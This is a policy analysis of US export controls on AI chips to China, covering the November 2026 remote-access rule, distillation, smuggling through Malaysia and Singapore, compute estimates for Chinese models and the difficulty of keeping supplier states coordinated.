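A customer renting chips abroad doesn't need a fast connection. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data and planned to take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by Fortune (2025). A model with 285 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 570 gigabytes and fits on a single drive. Suppliers can end a rental contract, but they can't take back a model the customer has already trained.

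Overseas data centers supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, according to Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected Chinese firms' access to overseas computing power to grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports both figures.

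If both numbers are right, Chinese firms have about 3.3 million H100-equivalents in all. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two earlier estimates, 2.7 million from counting chips and 2.8 million from adding up the work that Chinese AI companies do. The second relies on a lot of guesswork, but the figures are close enough to make 30% plausible.

Washington had let Chinese companies keep renting chips abroad partly by choice. The arguments for leaving rentals alone, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), are that they let American officials see what Chinese companies are doing, keep customers for American cloud firms, and give Washington access it can later cut off. But *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 BIS began to map these rentals, after Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, drew attention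 to them.

### The rule of November 2026

The new license requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies also covers customers from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. It applies only above a certain amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS uses to compare chips:

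TPP of one chip = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The law firm Perkins Coie gives an equivalence from the old AI Diffusion Rule that implies the same figure, 790 million TPP for roughly 50,000 top chips. The threshold is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between buildings, because BIS adds up data centers that are networked to work as one. The license requirement also applies if an operator buys chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese ones. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Officials will judge applications case by case.

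Five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, now need licenses for advanced chips, and companies headquartered in the United States are exempt there only if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The licensing threshold of 760 H100s per data center is low compared with what it takes to compete to build the best model. At 40% utilization, 760 H100s would take about ten years to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run. Chinese firms would need about 1,300 separate data centers to replace a million rented H100-equivalents without a license. But an agreement with a strict cap on training compute would need a lower threshold, because 760 H100s could do about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. That is nearly as much as DeepSeek-V3's training took and more than twice the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

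The rule has other weak points. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), explains that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies because they don't pose the same threat. But the same chips can train language models, and an operator may not know what its tenant is running. Chinese companies could also rent through firms that hide who owns them. BIS requires operators to look into ownership, but smugglers have already used shell companies effectively.

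For chips that are already abroad, the penalty for continuing without a license is mainly "future export restrictions". This should worry an operator that wants Nvidia's next chips much more than one that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of past rentals contestable. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would give the policy a firmer legal basis by extending export control law to remote access.

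### The first effects

Chinese companies reacted within days. On November 18, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said a future version of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop with less computing power. "It sets everyone back in China," he told investors. A day later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company might lower its long-term target for expanding its data centers.

Kok and colleagues report that bankers have paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance. They also report that at least two of Nvidia's server partners have suspended deliveries in Southeast Asia. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule.

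These are early signs, and most existing services can run until February. Lau and Wu were speaking to investors, so they had little reason to exaggerate the damage, although they could conveniently blame slow progress on a new rule. The effect will depend a lot on how many licenses Washington grants.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training to China and keep serving users from abroad. This makes sense under the threshold, because separate small clusters can each answer users' requests, while a large training run needs thousands of chips working together. Training would then depend more on Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips and legally sold Nvidia chips. An analyst at Maybank, a Malaysian bank, expects startups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, since they would have to rent computing power from larger Chinese rivals.

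The speed of the reaction supports the argument that rentals give Washington leverage, since it can end most large ones in 90 days.

### Distillation

Distillation gets around chip controls without moving any chips. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Someone else's chips have already done the heavy computing needed to build the stronger model.

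The training itself can take very little computing power. A standard approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so training it on a billion tokens of another model's answers would take about 2.2 × 10^20 operations (FLOP). One H100 could do that many in about six days, though in practice the model would be spread across many chips. DeepSeek-V3's original training took more than 10,000 times as many operations.

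A developer that uses distillation still needs chips to experiment and to serve users, and it must first have a capable model to improve.

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models to build competing ones. Chinese officials defended the practice as a standard technique in talks with the United States that July, according to the November 2026 Reuters article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

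It is harder to say how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the official's account makes the chip controls look more successful and the other account gives Chinese engineers more credit. The second view seems more likely, because Chinese developers also had a good deal of rented and smuggled computing power.

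If American companies block distillation over the next year while the new rule cuts off rentals, and Chinese models then fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

American developers can look for accounts used to ask suspiciously large or systematic sets of questions, check who their customers are, and hide more of their models' reasoning. But a customer can spread its questions over many accounts, and each account may look like it belongs to an ordinary user. Blocking accounts also can't protect models with open weights, because people can run them without an account.

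If members of an agreement stopped training stronger models, a holdout could use distillation to get close to their level, but it would need its own chips and research to go much further. Distillation is therefore a bigger obstacle to keeping China behind the United States than to keeping it below a limit that members also follow.

### Small states as conduits

About half of the computing power that Chinese firms use may depend on routes through other countries. Firms rent roughly 30% of the total abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of the computing power inside China at the end of 2025, and a third of the remaining 70% is about 23% of the total. These estimates are rough and come from different dates, and not every smuggled chip passed through a small state. Still, Malaysia and Singapore appear repeatedly in both the smuggling cases and the rental business.

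Neither country makes advanced AI chips, so suppliers could fairly easily have refused to sell to them. They sold to both anyway because both were good customers with legitimate data centers. As a result, a major power got many of the chips that suppliers would not sell it directly.

Malaysia could weaken an agreement without training a dangerous model of its own, by hosting a Chinese developer. Suppliers therefore have to consider who else might use the chips they sell to a small state. Denying chips to Malaysia would restrain China more than the size of Malaysia's own AI industry suggests. People who argue that denial works against small states but not large ones are treating the two as separate targets.

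A small state can't easily replace Nvidia's chips, so it has a strong reason to police the ones it has. This gives suppliers some leverage over China that they would otherwise lack. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it may impose import restrictions or tighter export rules on countries that tolerate evasion. Singapore had already charged three people with fraud over servers in 2025, in a case involving $390 million of transactions.

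Licenses also slow down honest buyers, who are probably the majority in these countries. If these buyers turn to Huawei once it has chips to spare, the suppliers lose both the sales and their leverage.

Smugglers can also move to other countries. C4ADS traced some shipments through India, which is not among the five countries that the new rule adds. The Commerce Department can add more countries, but India is a much larger market than Malaysia and is better able to resist American pressure.

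## How much computing power a holdout needs

Cutting off rented and smuggled chips would probably leave Chinese developers further behind American ones. But it might not keep them below a fixed limit, because even a very large training run needs only a small part of Huawei's yearly chip output.

### A year of Huawei's chips

Suppose all of Huawei's chip output for 2026, 880,000 H100-equivalents, were used for a single training run at 40% of its rated speed. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 FLOP per second, so the chips would together do 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take just over three days, and one of 10^24 FLOP would take under an hour.

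The table repeats the calculation with fewer chips and lower utilization. The Chinese HBM rows count only chips whose fast memory comes from Chinese factories. Epoch AI estimates that these chips give Huawei about 1/200 of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 115,000.

| Chips in the run | H100-equivalents | Utilization | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
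| All of Huawei's 2026 output | 880,000 | 40% | 3.3 days | 47 minutes |
| All of Huawei's 2026 output | 880,000 | 20% | 6.6 days | 1.6 hours |
| A tenth of the output | 88,000 | 40% | 33 days | 8 hours |
| A tenth of the output | 88,000 | 20% | 66 days | 16 hours |
| Chinese HBM only | 115,000 | 40% | 25 days | 6 hours |
| Chinese HBM only | 115,000 | 20% | 50 days | 12 hours |
| A tenth of the Chinese HBM chips | 11,500 | 20% | 17 months | 5 days |

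Nobody could train a model in three days this way in practice, because training updates a model many thousands of times in sequence, and beyond some point extra chips stop making each update faster. The chips also leave the factory over twelve months and go to many customers, so someone would have to gather them in one place or a few well-connected ones. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt site is twelve months.

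Networking is harder for Huawei than for Nvidia because Huawei's chips are weaker, so each run needs more of them. Huawei's largest system for 2026 links 8,192 chips, but data passing between distant chips must cross several layers of shared connections, which can get congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei doesn't publish the measurements that would show how well this works. A run of 88,000 H100-equivalents would need about twenty such systems working together. Meituan's run on 50,000 Chinese chips suggests that engineers can train at close to this scale, though perhaps at well below 40% utilization.

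Memory also matters, because the 950PR, which accounts for 43% of the 880,000, has slow conventional memory. Without the 950PR, the run of 10^26 FLOP would take six days instead of three.

The larger omission is all the other uses of chips. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to an official estimate in Tao (2026), *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, and serving them takes a lot of computing power. Developers also run many experiments before a final training run, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that experiments take most of the compute at AI companies, including Chinese ones such as MiniMax and Zhipu. If the final run used only a tenth of a project's compute, a 10^26 FLOP model would take 10^27 FLOP in all. A tenth of Huawei's output could do that in about eleven months.

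A realistic Chinese project would still cross the limit, though it would take months rather than days. To keep a developer from doing 10^26 FLOP in a year, suppliers would have to leave it with fewer than 8,000 H100-equivalents, about 1% of Huawei's 2026 output, and to keep it from doing 10^24 FLOP they would have to leave it with fewer than 80.

Denying a country chips can restrain it more if dangerous AI takes much more computing power to train. The largest training run in Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at a speculative 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose the level an agreement aims to prevent takes 10^28 FLOP, twenty times as much. That training run would take eleven months on all the chips Huawei produces in 2026, and nine years on a tenth of them. Few developers would start a nine-year training run, so a chip shortage would then restrain China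 in an absolute sense, at least for a while.

### The same chips go further every year

Better methods and data, or algorithmic progress, shrink these requirements over time. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, uses the same threefold yearly rate as Scher and colleagues, from an estimate by Ho and colleagues. After *t* years:

FLOP needed = FLOP needed today / 3^t

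That is a factor of 27 in three years and 243 in five. The table applies this rate to two levels of capability, assuming 40% utilization.

| | Today | In 3 years | In 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100s needed to reach, in 100 days, what takes 10^26 FLOP today | 29,000 | 1,070 | 120 |
| Time for 88,000 H100-equivalents to reach what takes 10^28 FLOP today | 9 years | 4 months | 2 weeks |

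A ceiling on a holdout's chips therefore works for a limited time, which depends on how far below the requirement it starts:

years until the ceiling fails = log(chips needed ÷ chips allowed) / log(yearly fall in compute needed)

If suppliers could hold a country to a tenth of the chips it needs, the ceiling would last about 2.1 years at a threefold annual rate. Holding it to a hundredth would extend that to 4.2 years. Each further tenfold cut adds only another 2.1 years and is presumably harder to enforce than the last.

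Chinese developers have already improved on earlier Chinese models with almost no increase in training compute. According to Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek used about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, and Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10^24 to train Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model released that November. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number, R1 scored 139 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145. The best American models rose from about 126 in March 2023 to 147 in April 2025, so the 6-point gain equals several months of progress at the frontier. Some of that gain may have come from distillation.

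The estimate that the compute needed falls threefold a year is uncertain. A rough check is to find a later model in the same data that matches an earlier one with less compute. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023. Two years later, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored somewhat higher with 2.3 × 10^24, about a ninth as much, which implies a threefold fall each year. But the implied fall is around thirtyfold a year if Gemma is compared with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released in June 2024 and scored about the same. The compute figure for Claude is speculative, and small models often learn from larger ones whose training compute isn't counted in the small models' totals. Estimates from pairs of models therefore vary widely, and a long-run average is more reliable.

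Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Because cheaper chips and competition also lower prices, this is further evidence of rapid progress in general more than of any particular rate for training.

The computing power a holdout needs could fall more slowly or more quickly than the table suggests. If it halved every year, a ceiling set at a tenth of the initial requirement would last 3.3 years, but if it fell tenfold every year, the ceiling would last only one. An agreement might slow algorithmic progress, since much of the world's algorithmic research happens at American companies that would have to stop or slow down. But a cap on training compute alone would not stop that progress. Finke argues that the members' own models would also keep improving under a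 cap, because methods and data would keep improving.

### Whether scarce chips slow research

A holdout might not get the full benefit of algorithmic progress if finding better methods also takes a lot of chips. Barnett tested this by cataloging 36 innovations in pretraining (the main, most expensive stage of training) used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate how many FLOP its experiments took and how much hardware they ran on.

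Many of the innovations took little computing power to develop. The experiments behind the Transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could do in 28 hours at 40% utilization. FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the Transformer's main operations, took about 18 H100-days. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of FLOP because they did the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could check them without training whole models. Some of these nine still needed many chips. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading a model over many chips, ran on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

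Barnett then found that researchers could have developed about half of these innovations under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap equal to the FLOP OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which probably have enough hardware already.

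But the requirements are growing. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, FLOP grew about 2.5-fold per year and hardware about 2.1-fold. If this continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. But they would hardly affect China, since a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output could supply 88 research teams with 1,000 H100-equivalents each.

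There are several objections to the study, and Barnett raises most of them himself:

- Papers describe the experiments that worked. Failed attempts and early exploration may have taken much more compute.
- A method that works in a small model may not work in a large one, and finding out can cost far more than the original paper did.
- Closed companies such as OpenAI and Google don't publish their innovations, which may have needed more compute.
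- The catalog leaves out post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning for reasoning. Post-training used relatively little compute until recently, but its share is growing.

The other large uncertainty could instead lower the estimate. Researchers with few chips would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner, so the computing power researchers used in the past may be more than they needed.

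Epoch AI's newsletter casts more doubt on whether developers with little compute can keep up in research. Some innovations, including the Transformer, save proportionally more in larger training runs, so they help whoever has the most chips. Companies with a lot of compute also developed most of the famous ones, such as scaling laws and reasoning models. This is a good argument that scarce chips slow research relative to a rival with more of them, but a weaker argument that they stop it. If failures and large-scale tests meant that each innovation in 2028 required 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times Barnett's figure, a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output could still support eleven a year. Barnett's whole catalog contains 36 innovations from roughly a decade.

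### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months.

Epoch AI measures China's lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese score on the ECI and finding the last date on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. On December 1, 2025, for example, the best Chinese score was about 145.3. The first American model to beat that by more than a point was o3, which OpenAI released on April 16 and which scored 146.8, so the lag on December 1 was seven and a half months. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, so it is much shorter just after a release than just before one.

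More recent measurements of the gap are mostly a little lower. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have disappeared. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind, and probably six, because it did better on benchmarks than in practical use. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. This is roughly a comparison of China with the United States, because most leading Chinese models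 are open.

Some analysts compare scores instead of dates. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. These numbers are hard to convert into months, because two models that have nearly solved a test will have similar scores even if one took much longer to get there.

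The lag also depends on the skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government institutes, found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest American models at cyber tasks such as developing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes CAISI's record of cyber skills since early 2025, in which Chinese models stay behind American ones throughout but both keep improving. A country can therefore remain behind and still pass any fixed level of skill.

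My best summary of these numbers would be four to eight months for released models in 2026.

 These comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves, so the true American lead may be somewhat longer.

### Why a 25-fold gap in chips is only months

Chinese developers lag by only months partly because they don't depend on Huawei alone. Nvidia makes about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, but counting smuggled, rented and older chips, Chinese firms have about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, perhaps a twelfth of what the rest of the world has. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, a typical Chinese developer has about a tenth of the compute of a leading American one.

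The rest is mostly arithmetic. Frontier training runs grow about 4.2-fold per year, by McGuire's figure, while algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these increase "effective compute" 12.6-fold per year. If two developers use equally good methods, then:

lag in months = 12 × log(compute gap) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

A developer with 1/25 of the frontier's computing power lags it by 15 months, and one with a tenth lags by 11. The frontier advances so fast that even a developer with very few chips reaches the frontier's earlier level fairly soon.

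Chinese developers lag by less than 11 months because they also learn from the leaders. One guess, in Epoch AI's newsletter, is that distillation can make up for having several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. If it makes up for a factor of three, the remaining gap is 3.3-fold and the lag is just under six months, which is about the lag observed. The match is partly luck, since all these numbers are rough. Researchers also reproduce ideas without copying any outputs. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers had their own.

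When AI progress speeds up, the same compute gap corresponds to a lag of fewer months. Thezvi made this point when discussing Kimi K3, writing that "the months are denser now". A shorter lag therefore doesn't necessarily mean that China is narrowing the compute gap.

The formula also shows why the current lag is a poor guide to what would happen under an agreement. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue for asking how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. They separate the capabilities China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models.

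Suppose members of an agreement stopped advancing their AI and suppliers froze China's stock of chips. A seven-month lag corresponds to a 4.4-fold gap in effective compute, which China would have to close through better algorithms alone. That would take about 16 months if algorithms improved threefold a year, or 26 months if progress fell to twofold without American research. Denying China chips could therefore roughly double or quadruple the time members have before China catches up, but it wouldn't keep China below their level indefinitely. China's stock would also keep growing unless suppliers stopped Huawei's production, which they can't do directly.

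### Forecasts since the November rule

In most forecasts made since the November 2026 rule, the lag grows. Ahmed (2026) gives a figure of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Tao cites a CNBC report that the lag could widen through 2027, and quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecom analyst, who thinks it "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much.

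People familiar with two Chinese developers provide the most specific evidence. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. The new rule could delay it into 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The Taiwanese outlet Yam News (2026) reports that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, may slip to mid-2027 because chips inside China can't fill the shortfall.

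Moonshot's estimate is consistent with Ahmed's. If each new model came as close to the frontier as before, but arrived every twelve months instead of every six, the average lag would rise from about six months to nine. It would rise more if the models were also weaker.

These sources are anonymous, and the worst case assumes a complete cutoff. Moonshot has already rented more compute in Europe and is considering Chinese chips. In November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company claims matches models three or four times as large. One would expect a developer short of chips to make this kind of substitution.

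Delays of this size matter much less for a fixed limit, which Chinese developers would still cross a few months later.

### Running many agents

Defenders of chip denial can reply that the computing power for a single training run is the wrong measure of what a country needs. AI may matter most when developers run huge numbers of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own), especially when those agents do AI research. Running them takes far more computing power than training one model, so a country with a twelfth of the chips could run far fewer agents.

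In a SemiAnalysis test that Epoch AI cites, each chip in an Nvidia rack produced enough text for about 55 to 260 simultaneous users, depending on the software. At 55 agents per chip, Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 would run about 320 million agents. Huawei's best chip for this work, the 950DT, has half the memory bandwidth and weaker software. If each 950DT could therefore run only ten agents, the 320,000 in the 2026 estimate would run about 3 million. By this rough estimate, Nvidia's chips would run about a hundred times as many agents as Huawei's 950DTs. That gap is much wider than the 25-to-one gap in computing power, though Huawei's other chips would narrow it.

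Agents that do research also need chips for their experiments. If experiments already take most of a developer's compute, adding millions of automated researchers would make chips even scarcer, and many of the agents would have to wait for results. Epoch AI and Anthropic both think automated research could therefore widen the gap in capabilities, even if the gap in chips stayed the same.

This seems right, and it is probably the best reason to think that denial will matter more in the next few years than it has so far. But the argument is still mainly about relative position. Three million agents working around the clock would far outnumber the thousands or tens of thousands of people who, by Scher and colleagues' estimate, can contribute to frontier AI research. Even if only a small fraction of the agents did useful work, they could speed up algorithmic progress, and the constraint from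 a fixed limit on China's chips would then weaken faster than threefold a year.

How much denying chips to a holdout restrains it depends on which danger the agreement is meant to prevent. If the danger is an automated research program that gets far ahead of everyone else, or a military and economy that run on hundreds of millions of agents, a chip shortage could hold China back for years. If the danger is a single model that can design a weapon or break into important computer networks, China already has far more chips than it needs to train and run one.

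## Whether the supplier states will hold together

A chip shortage could hold China back for years only if the suppliers refused to sell to it for that long. Each supplier loses sales by refusing and has to worry that another will take them.

### Why each supplier gains by selling

A buyer that can get the same machine from two countries needs only one of them to sell. Suppose countries A and B make equally good chipmaking machines, and a holdout's orders would bring in $10 billion of profit a year, split equally if both sold. Each country values keeping the holdout without machines at $6 billion a year, but both would lose that benefit if either sold. The table shows what each country would gain, in billions of dollars a year.

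| | B refuses | B sells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A refuses | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
| A sells | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

Both countries do better if both refuse than if both sell. But A always gains by selling, since it gets 10 instead of 6 if B refuses, and 5 instead of 0 if B sells. The same is true for B, so without some further arrangement both will sell.

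The supplier states might still hold together if they expect to deal with each other for a long time. If one sale by state A ends the cooperation, A gains $4 billion in the first year and then loses $1 billion in every later year, because it gets $5 billion instead of $6 billion. The losses take four more years to cancel the gain, and a government that expects to be out of office by then may not care much about them.

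Punishment works faster. A third country can impose a cost on any supplier that sells, but the holdout can also impose a cost on any supplier that refuses. A does better by refusing, whatever B does, only if:

penalty for selling > $5 billion + cost of the holdout's retaliation

In practice Washington threatens the penalty and Beijing the retaliation.

This problem affects even EUV lithography, where ASML has no competitor, because other suppliers can partly undo ASML's refusal to sell. A factory without EUV has to use multipatterning, which needs good machines for depositing and etching layers, and American and Japanese firms make most of those. *Challenges to Chokepoints* reports that Dutch officials had long complained that American machines of this kind were helping Chinese firms make up for the lack of EUV. Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed American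 and Dutch officials for the study.

### Washington's reversals on the H20 and H200

The United States designed most of the controls, but it has been an unreliable member of the coalition. The Trump administration barred sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In December President Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) puts at about six times as powerful as the H20.

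The American government takes 25% of the value of these sales. American law forbids fees for export licenses, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration collects the money as an import tariff. H200s made in Taiwan travel to the United States for a security review, incur the tariff there, and then go on to China. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the legality of this arrangement as uncertain. But Nvidia has little reason to sue, because if it won, the government could refuse the licenses.

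Nvidia shipped few H200 chips to China at first. In February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July another official described the exports so far as "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first substantial deliveries in August.

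Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, and stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If each chip cost around $30,000, Nvidia sold about 80,000 of them, and the American government's share was roughly $600 million. That is a small sum for a government, but Washington now earns money when it allows chips through its own controls.

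Supporters of the sales also have a strategic argument. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes a "moving gap" doctrine, under which Nvidia sells China the previous generation of chips and uses the revenue to develop the next one. The institute says Washington now aims for a gap of 6 to 18 months, down from four to five years early in the Biden administration. The doctrine resembles the "sliding scale" approach that Sullivan dropped in 2022. If an agreement set a fixed limit on training, such sales would give China chips it could use to exceed that limit.

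American policy may soon change again. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said in late November that Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, Tao reports. Congress could also take the decision from the president. One bill, H.R. 6875, would generally bar licenses for certain chips to China unless Congress approved each one by law.

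The reversals followed trade negotiations more than any change in what the chips can do. Trump's H200 decision came after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang. So an ally that gives up sales at Washington's request can't be confident that Washington will still be refusing such sales itself a year later.

### Bargaining over chipmaking machines, 2022 to 2024

The United States began by restricting its own firms. In October 2022 it imposed controls on 11 types of American chipmaking equipment, which hurt Lam Research most. Allies had been asking for proof that the United States had "skin in the game", and Alan Estevez, who then ran export controls at the Commerce Department, publicly called the new rules a "down payment".

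Washington needed both the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports. Japan's Nikon is ASML's only competitor in immersion DUV machines, so if only the Dutch had restricted sales, Chinese customers could have turned to Nikon. Tokyo Electron also competes with the American makers of other machines. President Biden raised the issue with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in January 2023, and Sullivan concluded an unpublished deal with the Dutch later that month. Japan's controls took effect in July 2023, about six weeks before the Dutch ones.

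ASML kept shipping machines to China anyway, under Dutch government licenses that allowed deliveries until January 2024. It reportedly sent 21 DUV machines in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's immersion DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023. Former American officials told Dylan that the timetable was part of the deal, but that they had not expected the volume. After they complained, the Dutch government revoked the licenses for two of the most advanced models in January 2024.

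In October 2023 the United States also claimed authority over older ASML machines bound for advanced chip factories if they contained any American parts. The Dutch government adopted matching limits in September 2024, which returned the licensing decisions to the Netherlands.

Dylan concludes that the Dutch government would not have acted when it did without American pressure. From the beginning, Washington could have used the foreign direct product rule, which one former official called a "pistol on the table". The Biden administration held back mainly because it valued its alliances, and several officials now think it should have pushed harder.

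So a credible penalty got a reluctant supplier to refuse, as the payoff example suggests it should. But it took almost a year, and the refusal was only partial. In 2024, China still accounted for 70% of ASML's immersion DUV sales.

### Where allied controls stand now

Congress is considering a much blunter penalty. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act (MATCH Act) would give the American government 150 days to assess whether allies restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines as tightly as it does. If they don't, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to the allies' equipment, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), a Chinese state news story.

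The bill targets ASML's less advanced machines, which account for about a fifth of the revenue ASML expects in 2026 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). It would also stop ASML from servicing such machines in China, so factories that already have them would gradually lose output as they went without parts and engineers. Dutch ministers oppose a complete ban, which they consider unnecessary and counterproductive given the controls already in place.

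Supporters have since improved the MATCH Act's chances of passing by linking it to the annual defense bill. Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", and that his main priority was getting the act out of the defense bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports that he now plans to appeal directly to Congress.

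This disagreement is real, although Chinese state media have an obvious interest in playing it up. It is also hard to separate from US policy on Nvidia's H200 chip. Washington won Dutch cooperation in 2023 partly by restricting American firms first. It is now asking ASML to give up a fifth of its revenue in the same year that it let Nvidia sell China billions of dollars' worth of H200s.

Too much pressure could also weaken the coalition later. American officials worried that using the foreign direct product rule too freely would lead allied firms to "design out" American parts, leaving the United States with no legal authority over their machines.

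The closest thing to a suppliers' organization is Pax Silica, a group the United States launched in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI. Its members include Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia, but Taiwan takes part only as a guest. The Netherlands attended the launch but didn't sign until June 23, 2026, during a trip Sjoerdsma made mainly to lobby against the MATCH Act.

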